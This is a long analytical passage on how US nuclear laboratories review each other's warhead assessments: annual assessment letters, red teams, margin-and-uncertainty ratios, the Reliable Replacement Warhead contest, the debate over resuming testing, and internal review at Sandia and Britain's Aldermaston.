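Shalles describes the cycle as it stood in 2020. In January the head of NNSA's defence programmes sends the director a tasking letter and a detailed plan with due dates. When GAO examined the process, these letters included a warning to the laboratories not to use their reports to promote particular upgrades, buildings or technologies.

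Los Alamos and Sandia write a joint report on each Los Alamos weapon. The evidence comes largely from surveillance, in which technicians take weapons at random from the stockpile, dismantle and inspect them, and test them in laboratories or in flight. The managers for each weapon circulate three drafts. Group leaders and programme managers at Los Alamos review the first in mid-March. The second goes to NNSA, Livermore, Sandia and the joint military and civilian groups that oversee each weapon in late April. The deputy directors see the third in early July, and the final report follows at the end of the month.

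The director appoints a red team in February. Its members read the drafts, interview staff and sit in on the director's briefings, then deliver a written report in August.

Livermore has four teams assessing Los Alamos weapons, one each for the B61 bomb and the W76, W78 and W88 warheads. They concentrate on nuclear performance. Each team gives preliminary findings to the Los Alamos technical staff in April and to the deputy director for weapons in July, then briefs the director in August. The director signs the yearly letter by 30 September, but the Livermore teams do not submit their written reports until December.

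The director therefore makes the judgement with a briefing from Livermore but without its final report. This may do little harm, because the Los Alamos staff have had the preliminary findings since April and can argue about them all summer. The order still seems wrong, because a director who wanted to check the details of an objection in September could not yet read it in its final form.

The letter goes to the two secretaries and the chair of the Nuclear Weapons Council. The head of Strategic Command sends a separate letter by 1 December, with help from a group of retired weapon designers, officers and other specialists who meet for a week each June to discuss the stockpile. This group reports to the command, not the laboratories, and points out where its views differ from the laboratories' views.

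The secretaries can add comments, but they must pass on every letter unchanged. The package reaches the President by 1 February, and the President must send it to Congress by 15 March. If the President misses that deadline, the directors and the head of Strategic Command must brief the defence committees by the end of March. A cycle takes about 14 months, so each one starts before the previous one has finished.

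Officials told GAO that if a weapon suddenly needed a nuclear test, they would inform the President and Congress immediately rather than wait for the annual assessment. They said they would consider other remedies before a test, including new parts, refurbishment, retiring some weapons or relaxing a military requirement. A director can therefore report serious problems with a warhead in the annual letter without asking for a test, as long as he or she thinks there is another way to deal with them.

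### Questions and calculations

When GAO studied the red teams in 2006, members could interview laboratory employees without telling management in advance. Some members had retired from the laboratories, which officials thought made them more independent. But the teams had no separate budgets and could not run experiments or gather data. They could only question the people who had done the work and make recommendations to the director. At Livermore and Sandia, staff outside senior management also saw the findings, whereas Los Alamos shared them only with its director and senior weapons managers.

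A reviewer who asks good questions can find an unsupported assumption or an omitted test result. A mistake in a simulation is harder to find if the output looks reasonable and matches the designer's expectations. To catch it, the reviewer usually needs another simulation for comparison, which an independent assessment team has.

The National Academies' *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review*, part of a 2009 study, explains why few others could do this job. Some people had suggested adding assessments that were as independent of the weapons laboratories as possible. The study's committee replied that an outside body could review the laboratories' approach but could not carry out its own analysis of their results. It strongly favoured having the laboratories review each other's work. The 2015 National Academies committee valued the yearly review by Strategic Command's advisers but did not think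 it went deep enough to count as true peer review.

### Margin and uncertainty

The laboratories used to rely mainly on expert judgement to say how confident they were in a warhead. In 2001 they began to develop a common method for expressing that confidence in numbers, called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). GAO reported that by 2006 NNSA had endorsed QMU as its principal method for assessing and certifying warheads without tests.

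The National Academies' 2009 study sets out the method. A warhead works only if a series of events happens in the right order and each event reaches some minimum value. The margin, M, is the difference between the lowest value designers expect in normal operation and that minimum. The uncertainty, U, is the sum of the uncertainties in those two values.

Dividing M by U gives a rough measure of confidence. If M/U is much greater than 1, the designers could be wrong by as much as they think possible and the warhead would still work. If it is close to 1, the system needs careful examination, and more urgently if it is 1 or below.

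The study's example is a detonator. Suppose experiments show that it needs 100 volts, give or take 5, and the firing system supplies 150 volts, give or take 10. The margin is 50 volts and the uncertainty is 15, so M/U is about 3.3. Engineers can measure these figures by firing large numbers of detonators. They cannot do that with a nuclear explosive package, so they have to estimate many of the figures with simulations.

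An example in invented units shows what a second laboratory can add. Suppose some stage of a Los Alamos warhead has to reach at least 100 units. Los Alamos estimates that it will reach 130, with a total uncertainty of 10:

M/U = (130 − 100) / 10 = 3

This looks comfortable. Livermore's team then builds its own model of the warhead and gets 112. With the same uncertainty, the result is much less comfortable:

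M/U = (112 − 100) / 10 = 1.2

Both laboratories expect the warhead to work, but their estimates differ by 18 units. Los Alamos had put the total uncertainty at only 10, and part of that was uncertainty about the minimum rather than the estimate. Los Alamos most likely set its uncertainty too low. Livermore could also have made a mistake, so the two teams would have to find out why their models differ before anyone changed the warhead.

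Until they do, Los Alamos has reason to be less confident. If it raises its uncertainty to 18 to allow for Livermore's figure, its ratio falls from 3 to about 1.7. If Livermore's estimate is right and the uncertainty is also 18, the ratio is about 0.7, and nobody should count on the warhead. The weapon is the same in every case, but without the second model nobody would have known there was reason to worry.

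The comparison is less helpful when both laboratories have the minimum wrong. If Livermore had calculated 128, the ratio would be 2.8, which would seem reassuring. But if the true minimum were 120, the ratios would be only 1 for Los Alamos and 0.8 for Livermore. This kind of error is a concern because, according to the 2009 study, designers rarely ran underground tests at the point where a weapon would only just work, so both laboratories have little evidence about where that point is.

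Some uncertainty comes from differences between manufactured parts, which engineers can estimate by measuring many of them. The rest comes from ignorance, including programming errors and physics missing from the model. A team cannot easily estimate an effect it has not thought of. A rival laboratory may have thought of it, or may get a different answer for some other reason, leading to a search that finds it.

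The laboratories had made only limited use of the method when the committee reviewed it. In the 2007 assessment they applied it to one measure of performance for each warhead, the one they assumed to be the most important. A Sandia representative said that its part of the assessment was "one percent QMU-ized". The National Academies judged the approach sound and valuable but said that the laboratories had not yet identified all the critical stages and their margins, and that the method still relied on expert judgement. These findings are nearly twenty years old, and the laboratories planned to use the method more widely.

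Los Alamos had designed the W88 to give a high yield for its weight, which left a small margin in one part of the weapon even in the best circumstances. An analysis of margins and uncertainties had already led to two design changes that the laboratory expected to increase that margin. The method had also helped Los Alamos close an investigation that had been open for nine years. The committee credits Los Alamos's own analysis with both results, so a laboratory can get some benefit from the method without a rival, but it cannot easily check by itself whether it has estimated its uncertainties honestly.

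### How independent the second opinion is

The independent assessments have considerable advantages. The teams report directly to the director who will sign the letter, so the designers under review cannot soften the findings before the director sees them. Each laboratory also builds and maintains a model of the other's weapons. If a serious problem appears in the W88, for example, Livermore will already be familiar with the warhead.

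Nobody wins or loses money from an assessment. Some current and former directors told the 2015 committee that this was a key to its success, because the teams could share their methods and results freely. This is plausible, because a designer has less reason to hide a weakness from a reviewer who cannot take the warhead away, and relations were much worse after a competition with a winner (see "The Reliable Replacement Warhead competition"). But the directors had set up the process and were its main users, so they were not neutral judges of it. Reviewers may also search less hard for weaknesses when they have nothing to win.

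The laboratories' own warhead reports add less scrutiny than their number suggests. Shalles says that nobody performs calculations or experiments specially for them. They summarise work that the laboratory has already done, and he adds that writing them "does not involve inter-laboratory peer review, per se". This is a reasonable way to write a yearly summary, since stewardship goes on all year, but writing the report is unlikely to make anyone calculate the answer to a question about a warhead that no one asked during the year. The independent teams therefore matter more, because the law requires them to make their own calculations.

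A greater difficulty is that each director judges his or her own laboratory's weapons. The director of Los Alamos gives the official verdict on weapons that Los Alamos designed, and also chooses which issues Livermore's teams assess. By law, each director reports only on weapons for which he or she is directly responsible, so the director of Livermore writes no letter about the W88. The President receives Livermore's opinion of that warhead as a summary written by the director of Los Alamos.

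The law limits this power by requiring the director's letter to summarise the independent evaluation and the red team's findings. The red team is also supposed to review Livermore's evaluation. A director could play down a disagreement but would find it hard to leave out, since experts from all three laboratories would know about it. This is a clear improvement on the X-ray laser affair, when Livermore's director could discourage a subordinate from sending a correction to Washington and no rule required anyone to mention it.

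Some evidence suggests that disagreements do reach senior officials. GAO found that the Nuclear Weapons Council's summary of the 2005 assessments recorded two disputes. The directors of Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed with each other about whether their scientific tools were adequate, and with the head of Strategic Command about the long-term need for nuclear tests. But both disputes predate the independent assessment teams, and neither was about a fault in a particular warhead.

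The public cannot tell whether the teams have done better since. The law requires the whole package sent to the President and Congress to be classified. The 2015 committee, which had access to the laboratories, did not trace any of the successes on its list to an independent assessment team. The teams may have found serious errors that remain secret, or they may mostly confirm what the home laboratory has already said. Confirmation would still be worth something, but it would be weaker evidence for keeping a second laboratory than a known correction would be.

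The teams' independence also depends on who serves on them, and some reviewers have served both laboratories. According to his biography in OpenAI's *Building the Future of AI* (2026), an event with the directors of both design laboratories, Donald Haynes spent seven years on Livermore's red team and had just finished his fourth year as chair of the Los Alamos team. His experience of both must make him a better-informed critic, but someone who has shaped the questions at both laboratories cannot bring a fresh view to either.

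Sharing computer codes would be a bigger loss, because the example with 130 and 112 only works if the two models can give different results. The 2009 committee wanted the laboratories to share definitions, so that M/U meant the same thing at both, but to keep exploring different ways of estimating uncertainty. That is a better rule than sharing everything or nothing, though it is harder to enforce when a common code would save money.

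### The argument over resuming tests

By the autumn of 2025, the annual assessment's conclusion about nuclear tests had not changed in almost thirty years. That October, President Trump ordered the "Department of War" to resume testing. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Energy Department, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so all the time without nuclear explosions. Some people thought the President wanted explosions, while others thought he meant tests of missiles and other delivery systems. Statements by the Vice President and the Secretary of Defense did not settle the question.

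State Department officials have since argued for explosive testing. In February 2026, soon after the last treaty limiting American and Russian deployed warheads expired, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said the United States was ready to match secret Chinese and Russian tests, but he ruled out a return to huge explosions in the atmosphere. *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) reports that Yeaw's main evidence was a small seismic event that instruments in Kazakhstan recorded in June 2020. China called the accusation "outright lies".

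Experts also dispute the evidence. The head of the organisation that monitors the test ban said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test, but that its monitors could detect only explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. A Washington research institute found no conclusive sign of a test in satellite images. In March Thomas DiNanno, an undersecretary of state, told senators that the Chinese tests were "in the hundreds of tons" and put the United States at an intolerable disadvantage, according to The Straits Times. Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization* reports that Yeaw made a similar case at Strategic Command's Deterrence Symposium, saying that suspected Chinese testing justified American preparations to resume testing.

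These arguments concern what China and Russia may be learning, not whether American warheads still work. The officials closest to the warheads say that no test is necessary. According to *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news report on myportal.gr, Admiral Richard Correll, the nominee to lead Strategic Command, saw no reason to test. In the same week as DiNanno's testimony, he endorsed the latest annual finding that the stockpile was safe and reliable, the report said.

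Energy Secretary Chris Wright told senators in May that the leaders of the weapons laboratories and the head of Strategic Command had "again certified" the stockpile as reliable on the basis of non-explosive tests. He added that a president might want a nuclear test for "other reasons". His remarks appear in *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*, by the Russian state news agency TASS. Russia has an interest in discouraging American tests, but TASS was quoting a Senate hearing. Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, supported Wright's technical judgement at the same hearing and said the President also had political questions to consider.

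Wright's statement is second-hand, but it is the best recent public evidence of what the directors think about testing. The directors' letters are secret, so it is unclear whether both design laboratories were equally confident, or which tests they listed as potentially useful. The directors have been more open about the limits of their models. When Thom Mason of Los Alamos and Kim Budil of Livermore appeared together at the event in June 2026, one of them said that the laboratories do not simply believe their simulations and have to check them against experiments and historical data. The speaker thought that artificial intelligence made such checks more valuable, because it is hard to see how an AI system reaches its conclusions.

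The experiments need attention for the same reason. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) says that NNSA's main experimental facilities at the laboratories were 20 years old on average in 2022. The agency has since identified 46 investments it wants to make in scientific facilities over two decades, but it has not fully assessed the cost of the staff, equipment and materials needed to use them. If the experiments deteriorate, the uncertainties in the yearly assessment will become harder to reduce, and the technical case for doing without tests will weaken.

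Another argument against testing is that other countries would follow an American test with their own and use the chance to catch up, as experts quoted by Losey (2025), in *Experts*, agreed. The United States has more test data than any other country, so it probably has the least to gain from a new round. Supporters of testing could reply that China is already catching up, but that reply depends on the disputed claim about secret tests.

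Recent American efforts have partly aimed to settle that claim. On 30 September 2026, NNSA set off a chemical explosion in Nevada to imitate a nuclear test in an underground space large enough to muffle the shock. Trevithick (2026) says in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the aim was to get better at detecting the kind of test China is alleged to be conducting. A week later, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the Trump administration was pressing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites.

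If the President does order an explosion, the yearly assessments could help decide what kind. The directors already have to identify tests that might be valuable, and NNSA uses their lists when it plans how to keep the Nevada site ready. A small explosion chosen to match China's might not be on either list. If the test came from the lists, each laboratory could predict the result with its own model and then check whether the result fell within the uncertainty it had stated, which neither has been able to do with a nuclear explosion since 1992.

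## The Reliable Replacement Warhead competition

The government has held one large warhead design contest since nuclear testing ended. In 2005, Livermore and Los Alamos each began designing a replacement for some of the Navy's W76 warheads. Each team also had to criticise the other's design in front of officials from the departments that would choose the winner. The National Academies committee counts the contest only as a design study, because nobody built a prototype. But one design did win, and the contest is the clearest case of laboratories reviewing a rival's work while competing for a prize.

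### A heavier warhead with more margin

Congress started the Reliable Replacement Warhead programme in its fiscal year 2005 budget, with $9 million that NNSA had not requested. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reliable Replacement Warhead Program*, lawmakers described it only as a programme to improve "existing weapons and their components". The Arms Control Association says it soon became a more ambitious effort to produce new warheads.

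NNSA wanted new warheads because it worried about small changes building up in the old ones. Cold War designers had sought the most explosive power for a given weight. Linton Brooks, who then ran NNSA, said this had left the warheads "very close to performance cliffs". By the 2000s each missile carried fewer warheads, so each warhead could be heavier. The first replacement would have the yield of the W76 and the weight of the heavier W88. Designers could use the extra weight to widen margins, make the warhead easier to manufacture and improve the controls on its use. In the terms of the yearly assessment, they hoped to raise the margin (M), since the uncertainty (U) was hard to reduce without tests.

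Congress eventually gave the programme dozens of goals, including lower cost, greater safety and less harm to the environment. A contest with so many goals has no obvious winner unless the sponsor says in advance how much each one counts.

### The choice of Livermore

Each design laboratory worked with its usual partner at Sandia. *Dazed and Confused by RRW Part 4* (2006), a post on military.com, says the teams submitted preliminary designs in March 2006 and went through peer review in May. That summer they were revising the designs in response to the reviewers and to the Project Officers Group, which represented the Defense Department.

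Before choosing a design, the Nuclear Weapons Council decided that the programme would not need underground tests, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. NNSA picked Livermore's design in March 2007. Thomas D'Agostino, the agency's acting head, said it had a "robust test pedigree" and that its closer tie to past nuclear test data was "the gold standard" (Physics Today's *LLNL gets RRW* (2007)). Closeness to test data was a sensible criterion for a warhead that nobody would test, though it favoured the more familiar design in a contest that the committee later praised for innovation. Livermore intended to adopt the better technical features of the Los Alamos design, according to World Politics Review's *Administration Moves Forward With Controversial New Nuclear Warhead*.

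### Doubts about certification, and the end of the programme

Supporters of the new warhead thought the laboratories could certify it without a test because it would closely resemble designs that had already been tested and would have wider margins. Critics answered that every new product has "birth defects", which years of service had removed from the existing warheads, and that finding a defect in the new one would increase the pressure to test. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb, expected confidence in the old warheads to increase as computing improved. A third group thought that neither old nor new warheads could be trusted for long without tests.

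The testing pause of 1958 to 1961 gives the critics some support, since several warheads that entered service without full testing turned out to be faulty. But designers at that time faced tight limits on size and weight, and the weight limit was looser for the replacement warhead.

The House Appropriations Committee told NNSA to have JASON examine both the rival designs and the programme's central claim, that the country could deploy a new warhead without testing it. The report was due at the end of March 2007, weeks after NNSA announced its choice, and reached Congress in late September. This outside review therefore came too late to influence the contest.

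Congress was already losing patience. Peter Visclosky, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for funding the warhead, complained that officials had thought hard about which design should win but very little about why the country needed one (Los Angeles Times' *Livermore is picked to build new H-bomb*). NNSA requested $88.8 million for fiscal year 2008 and received nothing, although the Navy received $15 million. D'Agostino (2008) argued for continuing the programme in *Statement of Thomas P. D'Agostino*. Congress again gave NNSA no money for the warhead, and the new administration cancelled the programme in 2009. NNSA had received about $70 million for it over three years.

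The military case was weak too. The Congressional Research Service quotes Barry Hannah, who chaired the programme's own Project Officers Group, as saying that the refurbished W76 met the Navy's needs. He said it was uncertain whether the country could make enough new pits in time, and that the Navy needed the extra safety features less than other services did.

### Criticism in front of the judges

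The teams criticised each other's designs at a large meeting whose audience included designers and managers from the laboratories and staff from NNSA and the Defense Department. According to the National Academies, this produced substantive improvements to both designs, but it also created "deep-seated negative feelings" at the two laboratories and a mistrust of NNSA that persisted in 2015.

The committee does not describe the improvements, so it is hard to judge whether a less adversarial review would have found them. But each team had just designed its own warhead to the same requirements, so it knew where the difficult choices lay. It also had a reason to look for serious flaws in the other design, since finding one might win it the contest. Cold War designers had seldom had both this knowledge and this incentive when they reviewed a rival's work.

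Designers who expect a rival to attack their work in front of the customer at such a meeting also have a strong reason to check it thoroughly themselves. The committee thinks the most important benefit of review may come during preparation, when designers repeat their calculations and notice that something looks wrong.

The committee's main objection was that the laboratories' experts had no chance to review each other's ideas among themselves, or to answer criticisms at a technical level, before they formally presented the final designs to NNSA and the military. By its account, the designers therefore had to face their rivals' objections in front of those customers. This is hard to reconcile with the peer review reported in May 2006, but that review may have been internal to each laboratory, or it may have been the large meeting itself.

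The committee says only that the setting and the early timing caused the bad feeling, but the incentives may explain why. In an ordinary review, a designer who learns of a mistake can correct it before the sponsor hears of it. At this meeting, officials heard about the weaknesses of unfinished designs from people who wanted the same contract. Critics benefited if a minor flaw sounded serious, so even an honest objection could look like an attempt to win. Designers, in turn, had reason to defend choices that they might have agreed to change in private.

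NNSA had arranged the contest, so it got some of the blame. The committee later recommended that the agency put its requirements, objectives and selection criteria in writing before work begins, which suggests that the teams had not been sure how NNSA would choose. Los Alamos lost, and its rival planned to use Los Alamos's best ideas. That may have been good for the warhead, but it gives a laboratory less reason to show its best ideas next time.

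The committee acknowledges that the cancellation made matters worse. During the Cold War, a nuclear test might have shown which team's objections were right. This time the teams did not even get a prototype, so both could go on believing they had been right. No one can say how much of the resentment came from the meeting, from losing the contest, or from seeing two years of work abandoned.

A prize encourages reviewers to look hard for faults, but also to exaggerate them. The yearly assessments avoid that incentive to exaggerate by offering no prize. The National Academies proposed keeping the prize but having rivals review each other's work first, so that each team could respond before presenting its design outside NNSA. The committee expected this to add no cost.

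This would spare designers some embarrassment, but a team that found a serious flaw during the private review might save it for the final presentation to win the prize, because reporting it earlier would help its rival fix the design. NNSA could refuse to hear objections at the end that a team could have raised earlier, but the committee does not propose this.

### Prototypes that would never enter the stockpile

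The committee recommended further contests, perhaps one every five years, in which the laboratories would design, engineer and build a prototype and test it without a nuclear explosion. Sandia would supply the non-nuclear parts. Experiments would use inert substitutes for the nuclear material, and the prototype would never enter the stockpile. Each contest would occupy a few dozen laboratory staff, with more in the first year. An advisory panel to the Energy Secretary had suggested a similar five-year cycle in 2005.

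The main purpose was to train designers. The committee also thought the work would help the laboratories understand foreign weapons and solve problems in old American ones. It expected the extra cost to be modest because existing research budgets, worth about $550 million in 2015, should pay for the staff's work anyway.

The contest of 2005 to 2007 lacked evidence from outside the two teams, which a prototype would have provided. A prototype could have shown, for example, that a factory was unable to make a part or that the parts did not fit together, but it could not have shown whether the warhead would produce its intended nuclear yield.

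Paul Peercy, a co-chair of the committee, blurred this distinction when he testified to a House subcommittee in January 2016. He said that the two laboratories' models give different answers and that the contests were needed to find out which was right (House Armed Services Committee, *National Academies Study on Peer Review and Design Competition*, 2016). Non-nuclear tests can settle some disagreements between models, but not those about what happens in the nuclear explosion itself.

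Jim Cooper, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked, "How do you make it real without it being real?" He also objected that the committee had ignored how other countries might react. The co-chairs replied that their instructions had limited them to advising NNSA. They had left out flight tests partly to avoid sending adversaries the wrong signal. Peercy admitted that some of the report's outside reviewers had not fully supported its conclusions, although the committee itself was unanimous.

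Cooper later asked in writing whether review might suffer if the same people sat on the boards of both laboratories. The co-chairs answered that the directors could avoid the problem by staying vigilant, but that is a weak safeguard if the directors answer to those same boards.

Garwin did not attend but sent comments for the record. *Physicists Present Divergent Views on Need for Nuclear Weapon Design Competitions* (Ambrose 2016) reports that he accepted that contests could refresh designers' skills and had earlier seen this benefit in the Reliable Replacement Warhead. But he thought the proposal was too vague for anyone to weigh its benefits against its costs. He also argued that the United States would rarely need a new kind of weapon in response to another country's improvements, and that designers could practise on work against proliferation and nuclear terrorism.

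Roy Schwitters, a physicist at the University of Texas, was harsher in *Comments on Peer Review and Design Competition* (2016). He strongly supported keeping independent design teams at both laboratories, but complained that the committee had not explained how NNSA would set up a contest, choose a winner or handle the results. He thought the yearly assessment teams had largely fixed the faults in review that the earlier contest exposed. This is true only if there are no more contests, because those teams assess existing warheads and have never had to review a rival's entry.

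The committee makes a good case that designers need practice. But Schwitters's complaint about choosing a winner is serious, because unclear criteria probably contributed to the mistrust after 2007. A contest for a prototype would offer a smaller prize than a warhead contract, which might reduce the resentment but also the effort each team put into finding the other's mistakes.

### How the laboratories get new work now

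Before the hearing, Congress had created the Stockpile Responsiveness Program in its defence act for fiscal year 2016. The program is meant to exercise every skill needed to produce a nuclear weapon, from first concept to deployment, though designers can exercise their skills without competing against anyone. Peercy told the House Armed Services Committee that the law fitted his own committee's advice and went further by including flight tests.

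The programme started slowly. In written answers to the U.S. House of Representatives after a hearing in March 2017, three members of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, said it would work better if Congress funded it, the Defense Department took part and the laboratories had the option of building prototypes. One of the three, Michael Anastasio, had also served on the National Academies committee, so their advice was not wholly independent support for the committee's view.

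The laboratories had meanwhile worked on competing designs for warheads that the Navy and Air Force could share. The Air Force and NNSA paused that programme in 2013, and the studies never went beyond computer simulation.

In February 2020 the directors of both design laboratories declined to say which laboratory would design the W93, a planned submarine missile warhead. "There's always competition," said Thom Mason of Los Alamos, according to ExchangeMonitor's *National Lab Directors Hint at Competition on W93 Sea-Based Warhead* (2020). Los Alamos has since taken on the W93, while Livermore is responsible for the W87-1, which will replace an older Air Force missile warhead. The government appears to have assigned both warheads rather than hold another contest in which each team criticized the other's design.

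Giving each laboratory its own warhead to design keeps both sets of designers in practice and avoids creating a loser. But when only one laboratory designs a warhead, the reviewers at the other have not had to solve the same problem. They may confirm that the design will work without noticing that a different one would have been safer or easier to build.

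## Checks inside a single laboratory

Los Alamos had no American rival for its first nine years and had to find its own mistakes. It found two that changed the course of its work, one in 1944 and one in 1950. Sandia, which works on the non-nuclear parts of warheads, still has no American counterpart, and Britain has only one warhead laboratory. If checks inside a single laboratory work well, a government has less reason to pay for a second one.

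### Two bombs at wartime Los Alamos

During the war, Los Alamos worked on two ways of making an atomic bomb. Its physicists expected the simpler one, the gun method, to work with both materials the Manhattan Project was producing, uranium and plutonium. Seth Neddermeyer led a small group working on the other, implosion, which many of his colleagues thought too difficult. Los Alamos assigned more people to implosion from the autumn of 1943, after the mathematician John von Neumann took an interest in it.

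In the spring of 1944, a group under the physicist Emilio Segrè measured the first plutonium from a reactor. It differed from earlier samples in a way that ruled out the gun method for plutonium. Oppenheimer abandoned the plutonium gun in July and reorganised the laboratory around implosion in August. Los Alamos tested an implosion bomb less than a year later and kept the gun method for the uranium bomb.

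The National Academies call the gun and implosion concepts "the original nuclear weapon design competition", since the work on each ran from producing the material to building the weapon. The description is generous, because implosion was a minor effort for most of the first year and both groups worked for Oppenheimer. Segrè's group also found the fault in the gun method by measuring the metal, so the discovery didn't come from the implosion group.

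The second concept, implosion, mattered afterwards because it gave Oppenheimer an alternative and staff who had already spent a year on it. If Los Alamos had dropped implosion in 1943 as too hard, the plutonium factories might have contributed nothing to the war. Having one director probably helped too, because Oppenheimer could move staff from one method to the other within weeks, whereas a separate laboratory whose future depended on the plutonium gun would have had reason to defend it.

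### Ulam's calculations

In April 1946 a conference at Los Alamos concluded that a hydrogen bomb of Teller's design would probably work. Robert Serber, a physicist who attended, thought the conference report too optimistic, but the computers of the time could not do the full calculation.

Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at the laboratory, and his colleague Cornelius Everett took up the problem again around the beginning of 1950. They worked through a simplified version by hand and found that the bomb would need much more tritium than Teller had assumed. Ulam and Enrico Fermi then found that the reaction would probably die out anyway. Von Neumann had meanwhile arranged a fuller calculation on an early electronic computer, and its results also cast doubt on the design. Teller resisted the findings at first, but by the end of the year few people at Los Alamos expected his design to work.

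The laboratory had refuted its own most ambitious idea before Teller began his campaign for a second laboratory. Ulam had no stake in the design, and his calculation did not depend on Teller's earlier estimates. Teller could argue with Ulam but could not stop him, because Teller did not run the laboratory.

However, the check came four years after the conference, and Truman had committed the country to the hydrogen bomb before most of the results were in. Los Alamos also relied partly on outsiders for the check. Fermi, a professor in Chicago, and von Neumann, who worked in Princeton, came as consultants. They had the clearances and the skill to help, and neither depended on the laboratory for a career.

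### Sandia's rivals within itself

Sandia can test most of what it designs without a nuclear explosion, so it relies less on review than the two design laboratories do. Even so, in the 1980s it set up a Surety Assessment Center, a full-time team that examined the safety, reliability and quality of Sandia's work and reported to the director and deputy director, not to the designers. In the 1990s it also relied on the distance between its New Mexico and California sites, which had separate weapons organisations and could review each other.

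Sandia's California team prided itself on designing systems unlike those from Albuquerque, and the National Academies credit competition between the sites with significant advances in safety and security. Management had to support the rivalry by sometimes moving work from Albuquerque to California, because the smaller site did not have enough design work to keep its staff in practice. California's work is now part of a single programme spread across both sites.

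Sandia's managers could create an internal rival and later absorb it. When the Energy Department considered taking warhead work away from Livermore in 1995, the Defense Department objected. The National Academies mention no similar objection to Sandia combining its teams, though their 2015 committee advised Sandia to have independent teams work on its most important problems using different approaches.

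The assessment group has lasted longer. Its present form, the Independent Surety Assessment team, reports to the director and is separate from the work it reviews. Its members are all Sandia experts, who serve for up to three years. Short terms bring in people who know current designs, but a member who expects to return to a design department may hesitate to embarrass future colleagues.

### The error in the safety signal

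Sandia's mathematical error was in a signal used by a system that prevents accidental arming. Cooper writes in *Mathematical Aspects of Unique Signal Assessment* that such a signal has to resist accidental arming even in abnormal conditions. A test can show that a warhead responds to the correct signal, but it is much harder to show by testing that an accident is very unlikely to imitate that signal. Sandia therefore had to rely partly on mathematics for this part of the safety case, much like the two nuclear design laboratories.

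The National Academies do not say how many in-house reviews missed the error before the reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment found it, or whether the Independent Surety Assessment team took part in any of them. Their committee warned more generally that a panel of insiders may be "so close to the technology" that it misses subtle weaknesses. The British reviewer, who had no background in weapons systems, may have checked something that Sandia's staff took for granted.

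The same committee wrote that it had looked for cases in which peer review missed a problem and had found no clear example. This makes sense only if Sandia's in-house reviews and the British review count as a single process, which eventually found the problem. A laboratory with no outside reviewers would have had only the in-house reviews, which missed it.

Sandia told the committee that its internal review teams, while looking for B61 bomb parts to reuse, had also found an option that saved more than $1 billion. Other teams found that a component or system was deteriorating, but these findings did not always lead to a full repair. In one case, which came up after a talk about a B61 rocket motor igniter, the review had not been rigorous enough to persuade the production team to spend the money.

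Sandia's own staff have criticized its reviews more harshly than the National Academies committee did. In *Effective System Engineering Peer Reviews*, a Sandia presentation, Artery (2015) reports evidence of shortcuts and says that a lack of independence and follow-through had turned reviews into "box checking". A shortage of independent technical staff was part of the problem. Sandia completed written rules for internal reviews on 29 September 2014, six days after presenting its methods to the committee.

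Under the process that Artery describes, staff rate how likely problems are and how serious the consequences would be. For the highest-risk work, six to eight people review the design over weeks or months and can carry out their own analysis. Some of these reviewers must come from outside. For the lowest-risk work, two to four people may finish the review in less than a day, and outsiders are optional.

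This is a sensible way to ration scarce reviewers, but half of the rating depends on what the staff are already worried about. A team that has made a mistake without noticing it will report no concern. The other half depends on the consequences of failure, so safety systems should still get an outside review. Artery also has the product team's managers approve the response to each criticism, so a weak answer could get through unless the person who asked for the review objects. She calls three trials of the process successful but doesn't list any errors they found.

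### Aldermaston

Britain designs its warheads at the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) in Aldermaston. The country carried out 45 nuclear tests in total, fewer than a twentieth of the American number. No other British laboratory can repeat AWE's calculations, so AWE has to compare methods internally, answer to advisers with security clearances and consult the Americans.

O'Nions, Pitman and Marsh (2002), in *Science of nuclear warheads*, give an example of the first. In a laser experiment, scientists compared a jet of metal with the predictions of two computer programs. Both programs reproduced the main features of the jet but disagreed about its tip, so the scientists knew where to look for faults in the theory. Los Alamos and Livermore settled their dispute over plutonium in a similar way. The British example suggests that a single laboratory can get some of the same benefit if it keeps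 two programs and can do the experiment, though it is unclear whether separate teams wrote the programs.

The main outside critic is the Nuclear Research Advisory Council (NRAC), which the Ministry of Defence established in 1996. It judges whether Aldermaston can maintain Britain's warheads without nuclear tests. Peter Knight, a physicist who had chaired another of the ministry's scientific committees, reviewed the council for the government. In his *Triennial Review Report* (2014), he calls the members "critical friends" and concludes that the ministry should keep the council. At the time of the review, the council had a chair and eight members, each working 12 to 16 days a year, and cost about £38,000 annually.

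Members now work 20 to 50 days a year, according to the government's *Nuclear Research Advisory Council*, updated in January 2026. If the council still has nine members, together they work 180 to 450 days a year, about as much as one or two full-time scientists. They can question Aldermaston's staff, as an American red team questions designers, but they could hardly build and maintain their own computer model of a warhead.

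Knight also describes an Independent Peer Review Group, which had examined particular options in detail for the ministry's weapons project team. This came closer to an independent assessment than the council's meetings did, but several people told him that the group had been "relatively dormant" in recent years. The group still existed, but the ministry had stopped asking it for work, and Knight recommended making better use of it.

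The council's advice did not always have much effect. Knight found evidence that it had changed procedures, but the council had repeated some recommendations from year to year, especially about a shortage of qualified nuclear staff. Some of the people he interviewed wanted the ministry to reply more clearly to the council's recommendations. Knight mentions no British equivalent of the American rule that a director's yearly letter must summarise the rival laboratory's findings.

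Knight also found that the council and the committee that advises on nuclear safety relied heavily on former insiders. Britain has few other people with the right knowledge, and new members cannot receive a full briefing until they have the highest clearances. He considered other arrangements but rejected them. Another of the ministry's advisory committees lacked the necessary clearances, and he thought the ministry's own scientific staff would not be independent enough. Secrecy also limited his review, since everyone he consulted came from the defence nuclear community.

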